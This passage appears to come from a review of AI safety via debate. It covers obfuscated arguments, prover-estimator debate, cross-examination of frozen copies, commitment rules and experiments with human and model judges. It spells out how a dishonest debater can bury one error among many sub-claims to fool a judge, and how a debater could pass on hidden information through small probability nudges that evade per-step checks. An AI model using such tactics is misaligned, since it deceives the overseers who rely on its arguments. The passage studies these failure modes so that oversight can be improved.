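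Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors, not counting the number itself. The honest debater cites the test and offers a proof that it works, consisting of a lemma and a claim that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

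1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater could reliably identify it only if they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong, without knowing which. As the debaters expand their arguments, every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. A judge who checks a few steps is unlikely to see a difference.

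Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so finding no error counts in the proof's favour. Their formal-logic construction gives a more general recipe. A dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F and chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true. The argument is that A is true and that A implies F. The debater then picks two more statements, B and C, also about 50% likely, and splits each part in two:

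- A is true because "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A".
- A implies F because "C implies that A implies F" and "if C implies that A implies F, then A implies F".

In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Exactly one of the four sub-claims is therefore false, depending on which statements are true:

| A | Other statement | The false sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
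| True | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | If B implies A, then A |

If each statement is equally likely to be true or false, each sub-claim has a 25% chance of being the false one. The debater can keep splitting sub-claims in the same way. After ten levels, there are 1,024 sub-claims with a single error, and an opponent who picks a sub-claim at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

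Cross-examination does not help, because the dishonest debater never needs to change an answer. A frozen copy of that debater can define every term and defend every sub-claim exactly as the debater does later. Neither can locate the error, so questioning the copy cannot reveal it. The honest debater has to guess which step is wrong, the judge will probably find the guessed step correct, and the dishonest debater wins without evading a question.

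Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. The judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but would have had to weigh two whole arguments, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

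Barnes and Christiano believe they can construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments can look much the same, with dozens of steps that must all be right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers and occasionally make mistakes.

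An argument that needs many errors to reach a false conclusion is easier to attack. Barnes and colleagues estimate that each time the honest debater picks half of the argument at random, half of the errors can no longer be challenged. With 16 errors, about one would remain open to challenge after four such choices. A judge can therefore trust an argument that survives debate if it is short, or if it could fail only by having many errors.

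### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the honest debater does not have to locate the error. The prover answers a question and breaks the argument into sub-claims. The estimator only has to say how likely they are to be true:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
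2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, then divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The prover gains if these new probabilities conflict with the earlier one in the predicted direction, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. The estimator receives the opposite reward.
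5. The prover chooses a sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of new estimates.

In the formal-logic example, the estimator can label F false and assign each of the four sub-claims an equal chance of being the one error. Each sub-claim then has a 75% probability of being true, but the probability that all four are true is zero, which is consistent with F being false.

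The prover must now find something wrong with these numbers. Suppose it picks a sub-claim and says that 75% is too low. If the sub-claim is true, the prover gains 0.25, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.75. Three of the four sub-claims are true, so a prover that does not know which one is false gains zero on average and cannot benefit from hiding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any prover, some estimator can keep the gains from dishonesty close to zero without using much more computing power than the prover. In the proof, the estimator improves its probabilities by playing the prover against itself until the prover cannot distinguish them from the truth. The computation required rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per round. One factor in that computation is about 4,000 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each round has to split a claim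 into only a few sub-claims.

An honest prover must also be able to win. The available reward grows with each round, so a prover that always tells the truth can recover its earlier losses once the estimator, or finally the human judge, stops contradicting the truth. But an estimator could be very wrong about the main claim while only slightly wrong about each sub-claim. The proof therefore requires the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

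For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. It would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of q claims that must all be true, ρ is q, because a mistake in any one makes the whole chain fail. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d sets the number of rounds. With d = 10, it is about 1/2,000 if ρ is 2, but 1/10^11 if ρ is 10. Rewards this small require extremely precise estimates, so the protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims.

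The original main theorem contained an error. It defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others. The July 2026 revision uses each sub-claim's own probability instead. Three authors found the problem and supplied the correction.

Stability affects the protocol's usefulness more than its safety. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them along with false arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. It leaves open how often this condition holds and whether a judge can tell that the evidence is independent.

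Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could already stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Another commenter asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving answered that the proof assumes the prover and estimator have the same knowledge and skills, and would not hold if the prover were a stronger or very different model.

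Other safety proposals depend on this stability assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. The safety case needs a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and it relies on prover-estimator debate for this.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts, and larger models checked the final sub-claims. The estimator learned from the correct labels after every batch of debates, and the prover learned from its rewards after every fifth batch.

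Neither improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed from the original model and usually lost reward. The larger models' results were similarly noisy. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the text.

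Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the protocol. They blame a mismatch between the behaviour that the rewards favour in theory and what models can learn in training, and argue that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the labels were noisy. They also trained the estimator to predict labels rather than to beat the prover, so its incentives differed from those in the theorem. The experiment shows that a basic version of the protocol is hard to train, but they did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so we still don't know whether a working version would resist obfuscation.

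### A game that may never settle

Barnes and colleagues suspect that their cross-examination game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing its own. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, but its frozen copies must give the same answers. Since the opponent is another copy of the same model, anything that helps the debater's copies agree also helps the opponent predict them.

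Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, with all four players copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If one team always plays rock, the other learns to play paper, and the first then does better by switching to scissors. Choosing at random does not help, because teammates who each choose evenly among the three moves agree only a third of the time. They suspect that training on such a game might keep cycling between strategies, but they have not proved this for the full debate.

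Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem by having the prover settle on a strategy first and the estimator respond to it. The theorem guarantees that the prover usually answers correctly at the resulting equilibrium if it has stable arguments and knows the answers to its sub-claims. Training still has to reach that equilibrium, and Guan and Hou's models did not reach it.

### Winning honestly while passing on information

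Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may be free to choose among several honest ways of winning. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants people to blame poor maintenance can win with true evidence of damage that also points to neglect.

In the 2023 protocol for random human judgement, nobody can estimate A's probabilities exactly, so B has to tolerate small errors. A can exploit this by nudging every probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each nudge affects the random results that the judge sees, and over many steps those results reveal the fact.

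The protocol's tolerance depends on a number d, which is 150 when K = 1. Holland and colleagues prove that nudges smaller than 1/(16d) change A's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. Until most of the fact is known, the information these nudges reveal grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the nudge. With d = 150, the nudges must be smaller than 1/2,400, so the proof guarantees a substantial leak only after millions of steps, but checking each step separately would not stop it.

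Holland and colleagues propose a sliding-window check, which lets B challenge A's average error over the last W steps as well as any single step. Because honest errors tend to cancel out in that average, the check can detect a steady nudge in one direction of 1/(d√W) or more. When A's claim is correct, an A that does not nudge still wins at least 3/5 of the time, but one that nudges this much wins at most 1/150 of the time.

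This greatly increases the judge's work. Detecting a nudge of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 steps, for which the judge needs about 560 times as many human judgements as for one disputed step. The debaters' work per step stays the same. The check also detects only errors that lean in one direction. A debater who nudged the probabilities up and down in a prearranged pattern could keep the average error close to zero and still pass on the information.

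## Experiments on questioning debaters and witnesses

No published experiment appears to have measured whether questioning a frozen copy of a debater leads to fewer wrong verdicts. Barnes and Christiano wrote in *Debate update* that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they gave no count of verdicts with and without it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, listed cross-examination as possible future work. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described it as a proposal.

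Researchers could test the rule by running the same debates between language models in three ways: with no questions, with questions put openly to the opponent, and with questions put to a frozen copy. Comparing the last two would show whether it matters that the copy cannot see the later debate.

The closest evidence comes from debates in which the judge asks the questions, from language models that question each other about facts, and from psychologists' studies of human witnesses.

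### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues let their judges ask questions throughout. The judges reached the correct verdict 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The debates were about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions on long texts. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could see only the passages the debaters quoted.

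The judge wrote first and then again after every round. Each time, the judge could use up to 750 characters to question either debater, explain a doubt or tell a debater what they still had to prove. The judge also gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, so continuing made sense only if the debaters' replies seemed likely to be worth the lower score.

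Judges in the consultancies could question the adviser in the same way. The ten-point gap therefore measures what an opponent adds when the judge can already ask questions, and does not show whether the questions helped. The evidence for the gap is also fairly weak (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the project, and the group of debaters changed over those months.

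The consultancies give some idea of how far a judge can get by questioning alone. Advisers who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Careful questioning sometimes brought out such evidence. But a judge who has not read the story does not know which passage the adviser is leaving out, whereas an opponent who has read it can quote the passage.

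The results were different when GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, replaced the human experts. Judges' accuracy was not detectably different between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). In the consultancies, judges did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie learns that the adviser is defending the wrong answer, while an honest adviser can never entirely remove the judge's doubt. Human advisers deceived judges much more easily, even though those judges were equally free to ask questions.

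### Debates with and without the judge's questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran what seems to be the only full comparison of debates with and without questions from the judge. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds about QuALITY stories. In the static version, a human judge read the finished debate. In the interactive version, the judge could comment or ask a question after each round. Both debaters saw what the judge wrote and could respond in the next round, so the judge had two chances to get an answer.

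Human judges were equally accurate in both versions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising because the interactive judges could steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

The comparison could still have missed a modest effect. The main test had 953 verdicts on 47 questions, or roughly 240 for each of the static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. With that many verdicts and 88% accuracy in debates, the margin of error on the difference between static and interactive debates is about six percentage points.

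Khan and colleagues also read every transcript that had led a human judge to a wrong verdict. In the debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes in 67% of these cases and had failed to address a concern the judge raised in only 5%. This may be why questions made so little difference, since a judge can ask for better evidence but cannot point the debater to a passage the judge has never seen.

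Questions made language models less accurate as judges. GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in 400 debates, and several models then judged the transcripts, all less accurately than they judged debates without questions. However, most of these judges were reading answers to another model's questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well a judge would do if it could ask about its own doubts.

All the consultancies that Khan and colleagues tested included questions to the adviser. Even in the static ones, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the adviser and a human judge then read the exchange. Model judges were more accurate in consultancies with more rounds, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the adviser. The extra rounds also gave the judge more of the adviser's arguments to assess, so the questions may not be the reason. Julian Michael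 points out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement.

Because of these results, Kenton and colleagues decided in 2024 not to test interactive debate. Their judges, all language models, could question an adviser in consultancy but not the debaters in a debate. The experiments covered nine sets of questions, including some on reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and images. Debate did better than consultancy on every type of task, even though only consultancy allowed questions.

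They also cut both formats from three turns to one, which made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. For consultancy, this is a rough test of questioning, because an adviser with a single turn has no later chance to answer a question.

### More recent debate studies

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The participants gave an answer, questioned either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds, and then answered again.

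In 140 of the consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Although these judges were free to question the adviser, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

Carro and colleagues let human judges question the adviser in consultancy, while the judges of debates only read a transcript. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.25% to 48.75%). Reading a debate therefore helped judges more than questioning a single adviser, although the study did not separately vary the presence of an opponent and the ability to ask questions.

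The table shows which judges could ask questions and what share of verdicts were correct. The figures come from different tasks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Judge's questions in debate | Judge's questions in consultancy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Yes | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | In half of the debates | Yes | 88% | 78% |
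| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | Yes | Yes | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | No | Yes | 57.6% | 48.75% |

Elasky and colleagues let a model judge ask questions between rounds in a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left questions out of their main experiments.

Those experiments suggest that the judge's behavior matters a great deal. Debate did better than open consultancy in three of the five pairs of debater and judge models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less itself once it had a critique to read. When both models came from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct consultancy verdicts they reviewed, but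 in only 16–31% of the correct debate verdicts.

Other recent results with model judges are also mixed. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning problems. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to accept a plausible argument anyway, and debate made this more likely. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers did as well or better. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance.

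A judge that accepts a critique without checking it might also accept that a frozen copy's answer contradicts the debater when it does not.

The weak results for judges' questions are not strong evidence against cross-examination, because none of these studies tested either of two features that set it apart. In cross-examination, a well-informed opponent chooses the question, and the copy of the debater that answers it cannot adapt its answer to what came later. In these studies, the person or model asking the questions usually knew less than the debater, and the debater could read the whole exchange before answering.

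### One language model questioning another

Questions from a model with the same knowledge as its target are closer to the debate rule. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, used them to find factual errors. One model, the examiner, questioned another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee had made, then decided whether the claim was true. In most tests, the two were the same model with different instructions.

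An examination had three stages:

1. The examiner read the claim and wrote questions meant to test it. The examinee answered them one at a time.
2. The examiner read the answers and could ask follow-up questions, for at most five turns.
3. The examiner declared the claim correct or incorrect.

The examiner read the answers and judged whether the claim was correct, without using a formula to measure contradictions. Cohen and colleagues counted the claim as rejected if the verdict was unclear, which happened in 9–15% of examinations. This rule would have increased both the number of errors caught and the number of true claims rejected.

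The examiner asked six or seven questions on average. It reworded the original claim as a question in about 60% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read. It also asked about the claim's logical implications or broke the claim into parts. For example, it asked for the birth order and ages of the Pevensie children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* when given the claim that Edmund is the second oldest.

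In one simple success, GPT-3 claimed that the composer Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb. When the examiner asked where Stravinsky was born, GPT-3 answered Oranienbaum in Russia, and the examiner rejected the first claim.

The next table gives the results when GPT-3 or ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times, with the majority verdict as the result. Some of the figures for true claims are calculated from other rates that Cohen and colleagues report.

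| Type of question | GPT-3: false claims caught | GPT-3: true claims rejected | ChatGPT: false claims caught | ChatGPT: true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (LAMA) | 78% | 5% | 76% | 3% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 72% | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Real users' queries (Natural Questions) | 77% | 20% | 76% | 12% |
| Facts about often obscure subjects (PopQA) | 71% | 20% | 84% | 15% |

Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18–23% of its false claims. A test based on the probability GPT-3 assigned to the words of its answer caught 70–86%, but it rejected many more true claims. On simple facts and trivia, about 60% of the claims this test rejected were true.

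Questioning was much less reliable on the harder sets, where GPT-3 rejected a fifth of its own true claims. ChatGPT wrongly rejected the true claim that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". The answers showed that Findon had two co-writers, and the examiner therefore judged the claim incorrect. In a debate, a dishonest opponent could present a harmless omission like this as a contradiction.

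Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to follow-up questions. For GPT-3, the version without them caught 65–71% of false claims, 6–7 percentage points less than a majority vote over repeated examinations. But a single examination with follow-up questions caught about the same share, 65–70%, so most of the improvement may have come from repeating the examination and taking a vote.

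### Sincere mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

The examiner had the most trouble when the examinee was consistently wrong. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, but it has six. Under questioning, ChatGPT said that 12 edges connect "its eight vertices" and that three edges meet at each one. These answers are consistent with each other, since eight times three is twice 12, and the examiner accepted the claim.

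In about 80% of the examined cases where a false claim got through, the examinee had given at least one other wrong answer that helped support the claim. A frozen copy of the examinee would make the same mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues also generated false claims by telling the models to answer questions wrongly. The ChatGPT examiner rejected 87–99% of these claims and the GPT-3 examiner rejected 76–99%. These rates were mostly higher than for mistakes the models made without being told to, probably because the models could often produce the right answer and did so when questioned.

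A dishonest debater would be harder to catch than the examinee, because it is rewarded for winning and has a particular answer to defend. Nothing rewarded the examinee for defending its claim, so the experiment shows only that questioning can expose a model that does not try to keep its answers consistent.

The examinee was also not a frozen copy in the sense used in debate, because its instructions included the earlier questions and answers, so it could make each new answer fit them. Putting each question to a separate copy that had seen only the original claim would have prevented this adjustment. There was also no opponent, and the examiner both chose the questions and gave the verdict. In debate, a separate judge might recognize a contradiction that the examiner had misunderstood, or miss one that the examiner had found.

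### Witnesses who change correct answers

Lawyers' questions can also make truthful people give up correct answers. The psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne tested this with five- and six-year-olds in *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened* (2003). The children visited a police station and later answered questions about the visit. Months afterwards, an interviewer challenged their answers as a defence lawyer would. Most children changed at least one answer, and they changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

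Tim Valentine and Katie Maras found a similar problem with adults in *The Effect of Cross-Examination on the Accuracy of Adult Eyewitness Testimony* (2011). People who had watched a video of a crime gave less accurate accounts of it under cross-examination.

Truthful answers should be easier to shake in a courtroom than under the debate rule. A witness has to remember an event from weeks or months earlier, while a frozen copy still has its own statement in front of it. Lawyers often ask leading questions to make a witness doubt what they saw, whereas the main purpose of questions in debate is to find out what a statement meant. Repeated questions in debate also go to separate copies, so no single copy faces growing pressure.

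A debater could still ask leading questions, and an honest copy might sometimes agree with them. In the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read, the examinee gave at least one wrong answer in about 14% of cases where its original claim was true.

If an honest copy wrongly concedes 5% of the time, and the copies err independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will. A dishonest debater could then show the judge only that copy's answer. Telling the judge how many copies gave each answer would make a lone mistaken concession easier to recognise.

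## Requiring debaters to commit to claims in advance

A frozen copy shows what a debater meant earlier in the argument, while a commitment rule binds the debater to a claim before the opponent challenges it. The digit-image experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 gives the clearest measurement of this rule's effect.

### The digit-image experiment

Two programs take turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, an image classifier that sees only those pixels. They reveal a total of four or six pixels, and neither may reveal any from the blank background. Neither program can misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one can choose pixels that mislead the judge.

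Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and left it unchanged during the debates. They did not train the debaters. Before each move, a debater simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and checked how the judge would rule, so the results reflect strong play by debaters who both know the judge completely.

If commitment is required, each program names a digit at the start, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits better fits the pixels. Without commitment, the dishonest program doesn't name a digit. The judge chooses from all ten, and the dishonest program wins if the choice is wrong.

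| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without commitment | Honest wins with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest program | – | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest program | – | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest program | – | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest program | – | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

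Commitment cut the rate of wrong verdicts by more than half, from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and gave the dishonest program the win if any of the nine lies succeeded. The program could still use whichever lie worked best, but it had to commit to that lie before play began. The judge's improvement therefore didn't come only from choosing between two digits instead of ten. Because the simulations involve chance, one of the nine lies could win by luck, so the researchers averaged three runs of each game. Without this averaging, the honest program won slightly less often, 83.8% of the time with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

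Suppose the image shows a 5. If the dishonest program hasn't committed to a digit, it can reveal pixels that would also fit a 6, an 8 or a 9, wait to see which of these the honest program rules out, and push the judge towards another. The honest program has only two or three pixels to make 5 look more likely than all nine alternatives. If the dishonest program has already named 8, the honest program needs only pixels that distinguish a 5 from an 8. Irving and colleagues see this as the reason short debates can work at all, since declaring an argument in advance leaves fewer arguments for the opponent to answer.

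Commitment also made the order of moves matter less. With four pixels, moving second raised the honest program's win rate by 17.4 percentage points without commitment and by 2.9 with it. A player who moves second can respond to what the other has just revealed, which helps less when both claims are already fixed.

Most of the lies that still succeeded claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge easily mistook a 5 for an 8, for example. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could not reveal blank pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke. A commitment stops the dishonest debater from adapting to its opponent, but it can still choose a lie that the judge is likely to believe.

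### From digits to sentences

A debater who commits to a sentence can keep its wording and still adapt, because the sentence's apparent meaning can change during the debate, whereas a number such as 8 means the same thing to the judge on every turn.

The digit game also has no arguments beyond the claimed digit and the pixels. In a text debate, a debater who has committed to the answer "the water spills over" can still invent, drop or alter the reasons for it. Most text debates already fix the two answers at the start, which is the rule that made such a difference in the digit game. It is still an open question whether debaters should also commit to the claims that support their answers.

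Irving and colleagues built a game that falls between the two. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel during the debate. In one example, Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each reply commits Bob to more facts about the picture, until they disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it.

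Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, though they did not report a count of verdicts. Bob's commitments bind him because checking a pixel can settle the dispute, but a debate about physics or policy may never reach a claim that can be checked so definitively.

### Commitment devices in text debates

If both debaters write at the same time, neither can fit its case to the other's in that round. Barnes and colleagues adopted simultaneous turns because they worried that moving first or last might give a debater an advantage. They also required both debaters to present an argument of their own, so that neither could spend the whole debate attacking. The commitment is brief, however, because each debater can read the other's argument before the next round.

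The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four language models debated subjective questions before a weaker model acting as judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing. Subjective questions have no correct answer, so this result does not show that the judge made more mistakes. Kenton and colleagues used questions with correct answers and found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns.

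Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge also has to read one side first. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the correct answer spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Carro and colleagues found the opposite advantage for model debaters. Randomising the order stops it from consistently favouring one side, but the judge may still make these mistakes.

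Debaters can also number their claims. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote, a debater can label a piece of text as, say, (3), and later write "(3) implies (4)" without repeating either claim. Labels save space under a tight character limit. They also prevent a debater from misquoting a claim or quietly rewording it, because the judge can trust that each label refers to the original words.

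Recursion commits debaters to a claim by making the debate depend on it. A debater who challenges an objection cannot then drop that point and win on another. Barnes and colleagues had no settled method for choosing which objection to pursue, so they made the test deliberately hard by letting the dishonest debater choose.

Barnes and Christiano later suggested choosing at random between the debaters' preferences for where the debate should go next. A dishonest debater could then ask the same question every time its preference was selected, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could check. To prevent this, they proposed deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next step. The debate ends if neither debater is willing to accept the deduction.

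Recursion on individual claims also fails when the claims are all true but misleading together, because the honest debater has no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to each round the question of which answer its claims support. The honest debater can choose that question and explain the misleading implication.

### Committing to a degree of confidence

An honest debater is often unsure, so a rule that allowed only unqualified claims would force it to overstate its case. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

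The scoring then has to reward accurate confidence. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater assigns it 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They propose scoring each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, relative to an honest debater who assigns 98%, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, it would expect to gain about 2 and lose about 10.6.

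Claims can also depend on each other. The honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true, but not which is false. Giving each a 50% chance would not show that they conflict. Barnes and Christiano have debaters answer later questions assuming the opponent's earlier answers are correct, so the honest debater can give A a 50% chance and then give B a 0% chance if A is true.

### Committing before the opponent chooses what to check

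*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that advance commitments can greatly reduce the work of checking a claim. In its protocol, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and marks each as true or false before Bob chooses one to examine. From the start, both sides accept a rule for deciding the main claim from the sub-claims.

In their example, Alice says that published research supports a statistical assumption, and the agreed rule is that most of the papers must support it. She marks two-thirds of the papers as supporting. As in the earlier example about drug studies, if the main claim is false, at least a quarter of those marks must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching a lie by checking one marked paper at random.

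If Alice instead marks 50 papers out of 99 as supporting, a single false mark could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. An honest Alice must therefore find an argument with some margin for error, the same kind of stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of the argument. With three levels like the one in the example, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch Alice 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would require examining about 970,000 claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that gets information about human judgement only through questions can do fundamentally better on such problems.

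Honesty is the best strategy for each debater in this protocol, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's. The proof that honesty is best assumes that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each sub-claim, so it does not cover a sub-claim whose meaning Alice can change after Bob has chosen it.

### Writing out the whole argument

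A commenter on *Debate update* proposed a stricter commitment. Each debater would first write a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, then read the other's. During the debate, they could quote short passages from these texts. The honest debater would point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If the objection was that a statement lacked support, the dishonest debater would have to quote the sentences that support it.

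Barnes replied that this works, but only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to write out in full. If every claim rests on three others and the argument is 20 levels deep, it has about 3.5 billion claims at the bottom. A recursive debate follows only one path down through those levels, while a written argument has to include every claim. In complexity theory terms, the proposal limits debate to MA, instead of the much larger class PSPACE that debate could reach in the original theory.

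Obfuscated arguments impose this same limit on debaters with realistic computing power, so the proposal may give up less than it seems to. Barnes thought the proposal was close to how people would run debates in practice. But Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with the resources to check every step could skip the debate, have the debaters write out their proofs, and use a model trained to imitate a human checker.

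Competitive debating has a weaker form of this rule. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommends the version used in American policy debate, where teams set out their arguments in opening speeches and may not introduce new ones in their rebuttals. This is meant to stop a debater from saving its best criticism for the last turn, when nobody can answer it.

Ethan Elasky, replying to the post, suggested a version for AI debaters. Each side would lay out its full case in its first speech, and later arguments could only respond to something new. The judge would disregard any objection that the debater could have raised earlier. Elasky added that speaking simultaneously would not be enough, because both sides could still save arguments for the final speech.

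A debater who must raise every point at the start has a reason to raise as many as possible. Policy debaters already speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. A language model that had to raise its points in advance might fill its first speech with weak objections in case one became useful, which would give the judge more to read. A length limit would prevent this, but the honest debater would then have to guess which points would matter.

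### Why written commitments failed in 2019

Barnes and colleagues tried to pin down evasive debaters with commitments, formal styles of argument and several forms of recursion before they adopted cross-examination. All of these methods ran into ambiguity. When the dishonest debater had to commit to a specific claim, it could often choose whichever interpretation best suited the part of the argument under attack.

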